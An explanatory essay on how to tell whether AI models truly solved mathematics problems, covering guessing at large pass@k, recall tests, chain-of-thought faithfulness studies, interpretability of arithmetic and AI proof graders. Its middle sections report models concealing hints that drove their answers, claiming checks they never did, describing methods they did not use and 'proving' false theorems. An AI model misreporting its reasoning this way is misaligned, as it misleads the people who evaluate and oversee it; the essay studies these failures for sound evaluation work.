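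Wang and colleagues attribute their result to the number of possible answers, since it is hard to reach the right one by accident when there are many. They contrast mathematics with judging which of two replies to a user is better, a task with only two possible answers. On that task, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its correct choices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%. The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the number of answers, because the researchers also judged the reasoning differently in the two tasks. For the choice between replies, they checked how closely the model's criticisms matched a person's.

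Newer models reason much better on hard problems. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* reported that experts grading full proofs from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 25% and every other model less than 5%, although such models were already doing very well on contests that grade only the final answer. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, so its 97% on the 2026 AIME is unlikely to have depended mainly on bad reasoning.

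GPT-5.5 still fell short of full marks on 174 of 400 proofs for the harder, olympiad-level combinatorics problems in *ComBench* (2026). Across all the models tested, the most common reason for losing marks was a missing central idea, which accounted for 41% of imperfect proofs. The imperfect proofs include failed attempts as well as correct answers with poor justification, so 174 out of 400 is not a false-positive rate.

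### Many attempts at the same problem

Even rare lucky answers distort a score when the model has enough attempts. Imagine a program that answers every AIME question with a random whole number from 0 to 999. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − 1/1000)ᵏ,

which is about 3% for 32 attempts and 64% for 1,024. On a set of 30 questions, the program would be expected to "solve" about 19 at pass@1024 without reading any of them.

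Mang and colleagues trained a small model on final answers. It scored about 58% at pass@1024 on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, slightly less than random guesses would, so the score is not evidence of mathematical ability. The model was not necessarily guessing at random, since a model's attempts tend to cluster around a few answers.

Mang and colleagues therefore also calculate verified pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that a judge accepts. On the same questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the model's verified pass@1024 was only 26.7%.

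The judge's mistakes accumulate over many attempts too. In a comparison with human annotators, Gemini accepted 9 of 304 flawed solutions, or about 3%. If a model produces 30 flawed solutions with the right answer to one problem, and the judge's errors are independent, there is about a 60% chance that the judge will accept at least one. Gemini also rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that the annotators considered sound. These rejections matter less at large k, because the model needs only one accepted solution. Verified pass@k is a big improvement on the ordinary measure, but at k = 1,024 a person should still read the solutions that determine the score.

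### Answers too large to guess

Another remedy is to choose problems with so many possible answers that a blind guess is very unlikely to succeed. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, takes this approach in FrontierMath, its benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, call the problems "guessproof". The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and reviewers check that the chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics is below 1%. A contributor recalls a stricter rule in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), that each answer had to be one exact number of at least about 20 digits.

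A 1% chance of guessing the answer is too high if a model gets repeated attempts, since it grows to about 28% over 32 tries. In practice the chance seems to be much lower. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems across 32 runs, but only one of those problems had not already been solved in other runs. If GPT-5 had a 1% chance of guessing the answer to each unsolved problem on each run, it would probably have solved many more.

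Even when the answer is a large number, a model can find a formula by informal inference and then calculate every digit correctly. Extrapolating from small cases is a common way to do this, and it can mislead. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair, one to five points give at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a case where extrapolation worked, on a variant of a public sample problem that depends on a formula from a 2020 paper. When Deep Think, a Google model, tried to derive the formula itself, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and guessing the pattern. Epoch AI designs the real FrontierMath problems to resist this strategy, but found that models can be very good at it.

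Small answers are even riskier to trust. In a 2024 IMO problem, a snail called Turbo must cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns that hides monsters, and the solver must find how many attempts guarantee success. The answer, surprisingly, is 3. Deep Think gave that answer in four runs out of ten, always with completely wrong reasoning. It sent the snail down two adjacent columns and argued that some third attempt must work, without saying which. The problem was public before the model's training cutoff, so the 3 may have come from memory, a guess or a vague argument, and the written solutions don't show which.

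Problem-setters can sometimes catch a model that relies on informal inference by choosing questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the benchmark's hardest section, mentions an unsolved problem of this kind. Its author suspects that models fail because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had to attempt a proof in his own research, and a model that did the same might discover that the truth is more subtle.

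*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025, argues that problems with numerical answers usually test different skills from proofs. Its author, an IMO silver medalist, finds that the main idea in an AIME problem is almost always familiar and the difficulty is in calculating correctly. The author had also helped choose problems for such contests and found it surprisingly hard to make creative ones. At the time, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with the help of Python, but as far as the author knew, it could not solve a single recent IMO problem. A FrontierMath contributor replied that the problems "vary greatly in guessability" because some contributors took the requirement to prevent guessing much more seriously than others.

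That mismatch has faded now that models also do well on olympiad proofs. The reply raises a more lasting difficulty, because readers can't tell from a single percentage how many of the solved problems were easy to guess.

An error in the answer key penalizes sound work and can reward a model that repeats the problem-setter's mistake. When FrontierMath appeared, second reviews of a sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Earlier scores for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are for the uncorrected version.

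### Checking for recall

A model can give a correct 20-digit answer without solving the problem if it has already seen the answer. In one popular test for this, the evaluator gives the model the first part of a benchmark problem and checks whether it can supply the rest, which tests its memory of the question instead of the answer.

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) shows that this test often raises false alarms when little of the problem is missing. Anand ran it on seven open models, cutting each MATH-500 problem after 60% of its words and flagging any continuation that closely resembled the original. The test flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words missing, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. When Anand showed the models 80% of each problem from the 2026 AIME, a contest newer than all of them, they completed 6.2% word for word. AIME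 problems often end with a phrase like "Find m+n", so a model can finish them without having seen them.

Anand recommends cutting the text at 60% or earlier, leaving at least 15 words to complete, requiring an exact match, and comparing each model with unrelated ones. If other models can finish the same sentence, the ending was probably predictable. With that comparison, the share of MATH-500 problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 22.6% to 11.4%. For the five models from other families, it fell to 1.6% or less.

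The test can also miss a model's earlier exposure to the questions. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could exactly complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems. Anand tested a model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and found that it had lost almost all of this recall. The further training may have removed the model's ability to recite the questions while leaving whatever advantage it had gained from seeing them.

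This affects how to interpret the miracle steps, because one of the models with almost no distinctive recall in Anand's test was closely related to Qwen3-4B, which Mang and colleagues used. That is only slight evidence that their model had not memorized MATH-500, since a model can fail to reproduce a question's wording and still reproduce its answer.

Comparing a model's scores on secret and shared problems is another way to check for recall. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems in the old version of Tier 4, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If OpenAI's access had inflated its models' scores, they should do better on the 28. GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on them, solving 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the secret problems in Tier 4 and worse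 on them in the easier tiers, with neither difference statistically significant. The samples are small, but they show no sign that OpenAI's access inflated the scores.

This comparison cannot detect when a model uses published research. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

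### Altered, new and open problems

Changing a problem so that the familiar response becomes wrong can expose both recall and bluffing. In the BrokenArXiv test from *Beyond Benchmarks*, models are given theorems from the summaries of recent papers, altered to be false, and told to prove them. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it cannot find a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Models may fail partly because they tend to go along with the user, who has requested a proof. Even so, a model that will write a "proof" of a false theorem may also invent a derivation for a right answer that it has guessed or remembered.

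New problems are the simplest defence against recall, and MathArena uses contests held after a model's release where it can. But even new problems don't rule out recall. Anand notes that MathArena found similar versions of several 2025 AIME problems that were online before the contest.

Open problems guard against recall better, because no complete solution exists for a model to remember. But if graders check only the answer, the model may again have reached it by informal inference. HorizonMath, a benchmark of open problems, accepts some formulas because they match a known numerical value to many digits, and describes such formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven".

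*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires proofs instead. It asks models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A conjecture is normally either true or false, so a coin toss would give the right verdict about half the time, but it would not produce a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the conjectures and the four other models solved none.

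Guessing or recalling a finished solution cannot explain a success on this test, but recombining known ideas can. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous open problem may be solved with a small change to an existing method, one that everyone had missed. Experts can need a lot of time to tell such a change from a new idea.

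## Finding out how the answer was reached

An evaluator who has ruled out guessing and recall still has to find out what the solution path was before grading it. Evidence can come from the model's written reasoning, an explanation the evaluator asks for, a log of the model's actions, or the activity inside the network. Some of these sources take much more work to use than others, and all of them can mislead.

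| Source | What it can show | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Intermediate results, failed attempts, use of outside information | Reading time; some companies hide the text | It may omit what decided the answer or include steps that made no difference |
| Requested explanation | A short, readable account of a method | One more question | The model may describe a textbook method that it did not use |
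| Log of actions and tool calls | Searches, files opened, programs run and their results | Recording software and long logs to read | It leaves out whatever the model worked out without a tool |
| Internal activity | Parts of the calculation itself | Access to the network and hours of expert work | The analysis captures only part of the calculation |

### Planted hints

Researchers usually call written reasoning a chain of thought, or CoT. Its faithfulness is hard to test because normally nobody knows what produced the answer. Researchers can test it by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

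Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this approach to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They gave models prompts containing cues; for example, the positions of the answers to the sample questions followed a pattern, or an expert seemed to favour one option. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if similar reasoning ends in different answers depending on the cue, the answer can't depend on the reasoning alone.

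Anthropic ran a larger version in 2025 with six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful texts were longer than the faithful ones, so an evaluator should not take length as a sign of openness.

Young then used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each type of hint, and in 10,276 cases a hint influenced the answer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also found that training mattered more than size. It tested whether individual reasoning steps were necessary or sufficient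 for the answer in 16 leading models, including GPT-5.4.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the classification method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, like the professor's, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than by chance.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a problem for an evaluator examining correct answers, because helpful hints are the ones that lead to correct answers.

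*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a text isn't unfaithful just because it fails to mention a hint. The test is based on the assumption that a network's calculation can be retold as a neat series of steps, but any such retelling will leave things out. This is a fair objection to calling the text false. It helps less when the evaluator wants to know whether the model solved the problem or took the answer from the prompt, because the omitted hint is then the information the evaluator needs.

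### Unjustified steps in Putnam problems

Prompts in ordinary use rarely contain planted hints, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on prompts without them. They first asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?".

Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered No when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and explained that the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered No 63% of the time, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Both answers apparently came from a general tendency to answer No to questions of this kind, which neither explanation mentioned.

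Such contradictions affected 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a "thinking" mode, where the model writes at length before it replies. The researchers accept that a question's wording might change which facts a model recalls, so each text could be faithful. But they could partly detect the leaning inside the network before the model began reasoning.

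Their second test is closer to marking an exam. It used 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, and left out problems with easily guessed answers. A model picked out the steps that each correct solution relied on and answered eight questions about each step. People then reviewed the steps it flagged. The researchers counted a step as an unfaithful shortcut if it was clearly illogical and the solution never acknowledged this.

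One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found one for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which would require c² = 3.5. It then announced that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1 only, is correct, but the model had shown a single failed example.

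| Model | Correct solutions | With an unfaithful shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 (18.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 114 | 5 (4.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 (3.7%) |
| DeepSeek R1, a thinking model | 172 | 2 (1.2%) |

In separate conversations, Claude without thinking mode and DeepSeek R1 found a clearly illogical step in each of their own flagged solutions. Arcuschin and colleagues infer that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the models may have noticed the mistakes only on rereading, as people can.

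The researchers concede that they cannot prove that the written and internal reasoning differ. In the example, the text may be a fairly good record of the model trying one case and jumping to a conclusion. Only the claim of "careful examination" is clearly false. Either way, a marker who reads the text can see the gap in the argument. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for finding flaws than for certifying that an answer is right.

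### Text that the model needs

METR, an organization that tests AI models, proposes a lower standard than full faithfulness. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares written reasoning to a scratchpad. A model doesn't need to write anything down to use a hint that simply gives the answer, but if using the hint takes several steps, the model will probably have to write some of them down.

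METR changed the hint experiment to test this. Since a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, METR used hard mathematics questions with whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model had failed ten times out of ten. It then added clues of varying difficulty. One is an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. According to the emails, the answer to the mathematics question is the pasta's original length plus 4, which is 11 + 4 = 15.

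For each clue, METR measured how likely the model was to work out the answer without writing. It then examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing anything. It found only three in which a model had plausibly left out its main steps and also failed to mention the clue.

This result depends on a lenient definition. A model could write that it saw the calculation in a dream, and METR would still accept the text if it included the calculation. When METR required models to mention the clue, they often failed to, even when the clue was complex.

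METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a solution had used a clue, without showing it the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Even at these rates, false alarms would outnumber real cases if clue use were rare. If 100 solutions out of 10,000 used a clue, o3 would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

METR also acknowledges that its prompt could have made the models mention the clues more often than they normally would. It wrote the unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Still, the detector's success shows that a text can be informative even when it omits the clue.

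Parts of a model's written reasoning can have no effect on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which corrupting a step no longer affected the answer once the text was about 70–85% complete. A grader who credits a careful check near the end may therefore be rewarding a step that could not have changed the result.

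### Reasoning from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University, including Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, tested whether the reasoning text has to make sense at all. They trained small networks from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They chose mazes because a program can check every line of the reasoning, which is impossible for pages of ordinary English.

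The training examples came from A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the number still to go. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the A* search and a correct route.

One network learned from 500,000 such examples. It solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of its correct routes came with a valid search record. A network that learned from mazes and routes without search records solved 10.0%.

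The researchers then shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the search from a different maze. A network trained on this data solved 83.3%, slightly more than the first network, even though none of its search records were valid for the maze in question. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on a different type of maze and tested them on unseen cave-like layouts. The network with matching records solved 62.1% of these, and the one with shuffled records solved 95.4%. Shuffling did not help everywhere, but it never lowered the score much. On one type of maze, the score fell from 54.0% to 52.6%.

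Mixing matching and shuffled records gave worse results than using either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the network benefits more from consistent records than from meaningful ones. A marker who read the output of the network trained on shuffled records would be grading a search through a different maze from the one the network was given.

These networks are tiny by commercial standards and never learned a human language, but the researchers report largely similar results when they further trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model. The experiment shows that text can improve a model's answers without describing how the model reached them, but not that this is usually true of the text large models produce.

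The maze result does weaken one step in METR's argument. The networks needed their text, solving far fewer mazes without it, yet the text was uninformative. A large language model is more likely to write something informative because it has learned from human writing, where the steps usually relate to the problem. Later training can weaken that connection. In 2026, for example, Google accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning, and the model then mentioned fewer of its shortcuts.

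### Explanations and logs

An evaluator who can't see the written reasoning can ask the model for an explanation. This takes little effort, and an explanation is easier to read than pages of working. But like the rules that models stated in the ConceptARC study, an explanation may fit the answer without describing how the model reached it.

In Young's data, a keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies that users see. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. However, the replies are also much shorter, and a keyword search can't distinguish an honest admission from a passing mention. Even so, an evaluator who read only the replies would have missed most of the evidence.

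A log of actions avoids some of these problems because software records the actions regardless of what the model writes. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily do. It wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the network. Claude also had no calculator, so if it had claimed to use one, a log of tool calls would have been enough to refute the claim.

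*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, warns against treating written reasoning as a record of thought. It treats tool results differently because they necessarily have a meaning outside the model. For example, whether a program returned 42 doesn't depend on what the model writes about it.

A log doesn't show how a model used the information it retrieved. If a model opens a web page that contains the answer and also writes out a full derivation, the log shows that it could have copied the answer, but not that it did. The evaluator can run the task again with the page blocked. If the model still succeeds reliably, it did not need the page, though it may have used it the first time.

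### Addition by trigonometry

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's method from its internal calculations. An early success was working out how a small network does addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 100 + 20 = 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorized those pairs while still failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. The researchers then took the network apart and found a method that no school teaches:

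1. The network turns each number into a position on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It adds the two angles with the standard identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 when c is correct, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.
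4. It adds up the results for the five values of k and picks the c with the highest total.

The sum 100 + 20 shows why the network needs more than one circle. The correct answer, 7, scores 1 on every circle. On the k = 14 circle alone, the wrong answer 15 would score 0.998, almost a tie. If all five circles count equally, 7 scores 5 in total and 15 scores only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead. This is much stronger evidence for the account than its fit with the answers alone, because it shows that the network depends on those five frequencies.

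The method is roundabout but sound, and it works on pairs the network never saw in training. The same network had earlier answered the training pairs correctly from memory. Anyone who tested it only on those pairs would have seen perfect scores both times and missed the change.

Larger models use related methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and proposes that the models add by manipulating it in a similar way. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition mechanism in the model Llama 3.1 8B that also represents numbers on circles. This mechanism helps the model work out which month comes six months after August.

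### A correct sum and a false explanation

Anthropic's researchers found a different method when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two calculations run in parallel. One estimates that the total is about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the total ends in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer.

This method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total, even though it looks like guesswork, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. The researchers also found the part that handles 6 and 9 active outside arithmetic exercises, when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from the volume number and when it filled in a table of astronomical observations.

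When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but they found no such procedure in the network. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Unlike Benny in the school study, who accurately described the bad rules he was using, Claude described a good rule that it had not used.

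An evaluator could therefore make the mistake of marking down the parallel method because it is strange, or of accepting the schoolbook explanation because it is tidy. Asking the model how it reached the answer would have led straight to the second mistake.

Internal analysis is far from solving this problem in general. Anthropic reported that understanding a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, that its method captured only a fraction of the model's calculation, and that some of what it showed might be an artifact of the tools. A solution to an olympiad problem can run to thousands of words. The analysis also may not produce a useful result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) checks explanations by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted, and it found that interpretability tools gave no improvement on Qwen3-8B.

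### A procedure for incomplete evidence

Most evaluators have only some of these sources. A customer of an AI company may see only the model's replies, and even a developer can't have experts spend hours on every answer. It makes sense to begin with the evidence that takes the least work to get and is hardest for the model to misreport.

1. Save the prompt, the model version, the complete written reasoning and the log before asking the model anything else. If the company provides only a summary of the reasoning, treat it as an explanation.
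2. Search the log for outside help, such as a web page or file that contains the answer. If there is any, block it and run the task several more times.
3. Find the steps in the written reasoning that the answer depends on. Look for values that appear from nowhere and for checks that the model mentions but does not show. A bad step is a reason to doubt the solution, but a clean text is only a possible account of the path.
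4. If the system allows changes to the written reasoning, test whether it matters. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four ways to do this: make the model answer without reasoning, insert a mistake, reword the text while keeping its meaning, or replace it with meaningless filler.
5. When inserting a mistake, follow the advice of Shukla and colleagues to change a single claim and record the expected effect first. If a solution multiplies 12 arrangements by 5 to get 60, change the 12 to 14 and predict 70. An answer of 70 suggests that the model uses that step. If the answer stays at 60, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it, so read what it writes next.
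6. If only replies are available, ask for an explanation and treat it as a hypothesis. Change something that should not matter according to the explanation, such as the order of the options or a remark about what an expert thinks. If the answer changes repeatedly, the explanation has left something out.
7. Save internal analysis for important cases where the evaluator has access to the network and a specific question, such as whether the model worked backwards from an answer in the prompt. Suppress the suspected part and see whether the answer changes.

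The evaluator should then record the path and the evidence for it, so that a later marker can assess that evidence. For example, the record might read, "The log contains no searches, and editing the key step changed the answer in four runs out of five." If the only evidence is the model's own explanation, the evaluator should record the path as unknown.

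## Marking a solution the marking scheme did not foresee

Graders of proofs and other long answers usually work from a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists steps or results that each earn stated points. Both reflect their writer's idea of how to solve the problem. A valid solution that takes another approach may contain few of the listed steps, so a grader who follows the scheme closely will give it a low mark. But graders who judge the argument without the scheme may accept one that is wrong.

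### How olympiad markers treat other methods

Markers at the top mathematics olympiads score each proof from 0 to 7. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) adopts this scale for ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs. Three models from 2025 wrote the proofs for 145 problems from six competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions. Each scheme lists progress that earns points, observations that earn none, and point deductions. The layout follows advice from Evan Chen, who wrote marking schemes for a smaller American olympiad, the USEMO.

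A marking scheme can allow for some alternatives in advance. For one 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem, the scheme gives two points for a complete proof of the polynomial lemma in the last step, whether the solver uses Rolle's theorem or Descartes's rule of signs. When the whole approach is different, the marker has to use judgement. Ma and colleagues told their expert markers to treat the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist, so that a valid new method could still earn full marks.

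Alternative solutions are harder to mark when they are incomplete. A complete proof only has to be correct, but for an incomplete one the marker must decide how much progress it makes on a route the scheme does not describe. The experts complained that the schemes Gemini drafted usually gave partial credit for steps of the official solution. For one USEMO problem, Chen's own scheme instead gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the contestant had proved. Suppose the task is to show that some quantity is at most 10. A scheme like Chen's might give two points for any proof that the quantity is at most 20. This works better for unexpected methods because it gives credit for results, and different methods can reach the same result.

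Two experts independently marked 41% of the ProofBench proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Markers who had not practised on shared examples, as these experts had, would probably agree less. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement while marking, which may have drawn their marks together. The figure does not separate unusual proofs from the rest, so it does not show how well markers agree on them.

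### Marking with and without a scheme

Ma and colleagues then had six models mark the same proofs with different amounts of help. OpenAI's o3 came closest to the experts:

| What o3 received | Average error, in points | Average overrating | Marks within one point of the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither document | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
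| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

With neither document, all six models gave marks that were too high on average, especially for weak proofs. o3 overrated proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It described a proof for one Putnam problem as "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With both documents, it identified a key inequality that fails in some cases and gave the same proof 1. The researchers read the 20 proofs on which the two sets of marks differed most and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error.

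The documents also raised the marks of good proofs. For proofs worth 5 to 7 points, o3 gave 0.8 points more on average with both documents than with neither. So a grader without a scheme is worse at telling good work from bad, not just more generous, and its marks are closer together.

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the reference solution alone barely reduced the average error, from 2.84 to 2.74 points, while the scheme alone reduced it to 1.30. A reference solution shows one way to solve the problem, but the grader still has to decide how many points to give a partial solution.

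Some of this improvement has little to do with mathematics, because a scheme also gives graders a shared way to divide up seven points. The human experts had used the same schemes as o3, and when the researchers gave o3 a different scheme for each problem, its error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20 points.

The researchers also compared flexible instructions, which told the grader to match valid alternative steps to equivalent items in the scheme, with strict ones, which told it to penalize any deviation. o3 did better with the flexible instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the strict ones, because they gave too much credit with the flexible ones. This is a problem for anyone who has to use a weaker grader. Most of the proofs in the set were poor, so strictness lowers the average error even if it wrongly penalizes a few valid alternatives. An evaluator who cares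 about unusual solutions needs to measure the error on them separately.

### How good proofs lose marks

The best grader in the study, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from o3, which works with both documents and the flexible instructions. Its average error was 0.93 points. It was more than one point too low on 12.2% of proofs and more than one point too high on 10.8%. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs that it had marked badly and found three main reasons for low marks:

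- ProofGrader counts abandoned attempts. On a 2023 Asia-Pacific olympiad problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote some wrong equations, started again and produced a valid proof. Human markers grade the final argument, but ProofGrader also penalized the false start.
- It penalizes one flaw twice, first by withholding the points for a step and then by applying a deduction for the same mistake.
- It demands justification for trivial steps. In a valid coordinate solution to a 2023 geometry problem, o3 gave one point the wrong label. ProofGrader then treated every later statement about angles and lines as unproven.

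None of these amounts to rejecting a method because it is new. But a grader forgives a wrong label more easily when they can see where the argument is going, which is harder when the method is unfamiliar.

A scheme can also make a grader too generous. ProofGrader sometimes gave high marks to proofs whose sections and lemmas closely matched the scheme, even though their central claim was false. It also treated fatal errors as missing details. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 based its whole argument on the claim that a certain expression is never negative, which counterexamples refute.

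### When the reference is wrong

A grader with a reference may trust it too much. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* by giving models false reference solutions. They used 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks, with answers that GPT-3.5 had written for an earlier study. Three people marked every answer, and their majority verdict served as the correct mark. Five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then marked the answers once without a solution, once with the official solution and once with a corrupted one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five, produced each corrupted solution by making one change to the official answer, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or multiplying it by ten.

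The average of the five models' marks was wrong by 12.7% of the available marks when the models had no solution to mark against, 8.3% when they had the official solution and 31.6% when they had the false one. With the false solution, many errors were between 80% and 100% of the available marks, because the models gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from it. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had considered fully correct.

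Even with the false solutions, the models ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the human markers did. They were following instructions to compare each answer with the supplied solution and to be strict, but the prompt also told them to give credit for a correct alternative method.

The false references changed the answer but not the method, so the experiment mainly shows that these graders rely on an answer key over their own knowledge of physics. That is a serious weakness when keys contain mistakes, as FrontierMath's did. The experiment provides less evidence about how the graders treat a valid new method.

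The results with correct references are more relevant. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers gave zero. With the official solution, this number fell to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that all the models gave zero rose from 9 to 12. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre football field is than a 100-yard one. The official answer was 9.4 yards, and the models rejected 9.361. They also rejected reasonable estimates of how many books a library could hold, and sound explanations that used unexpected wording.

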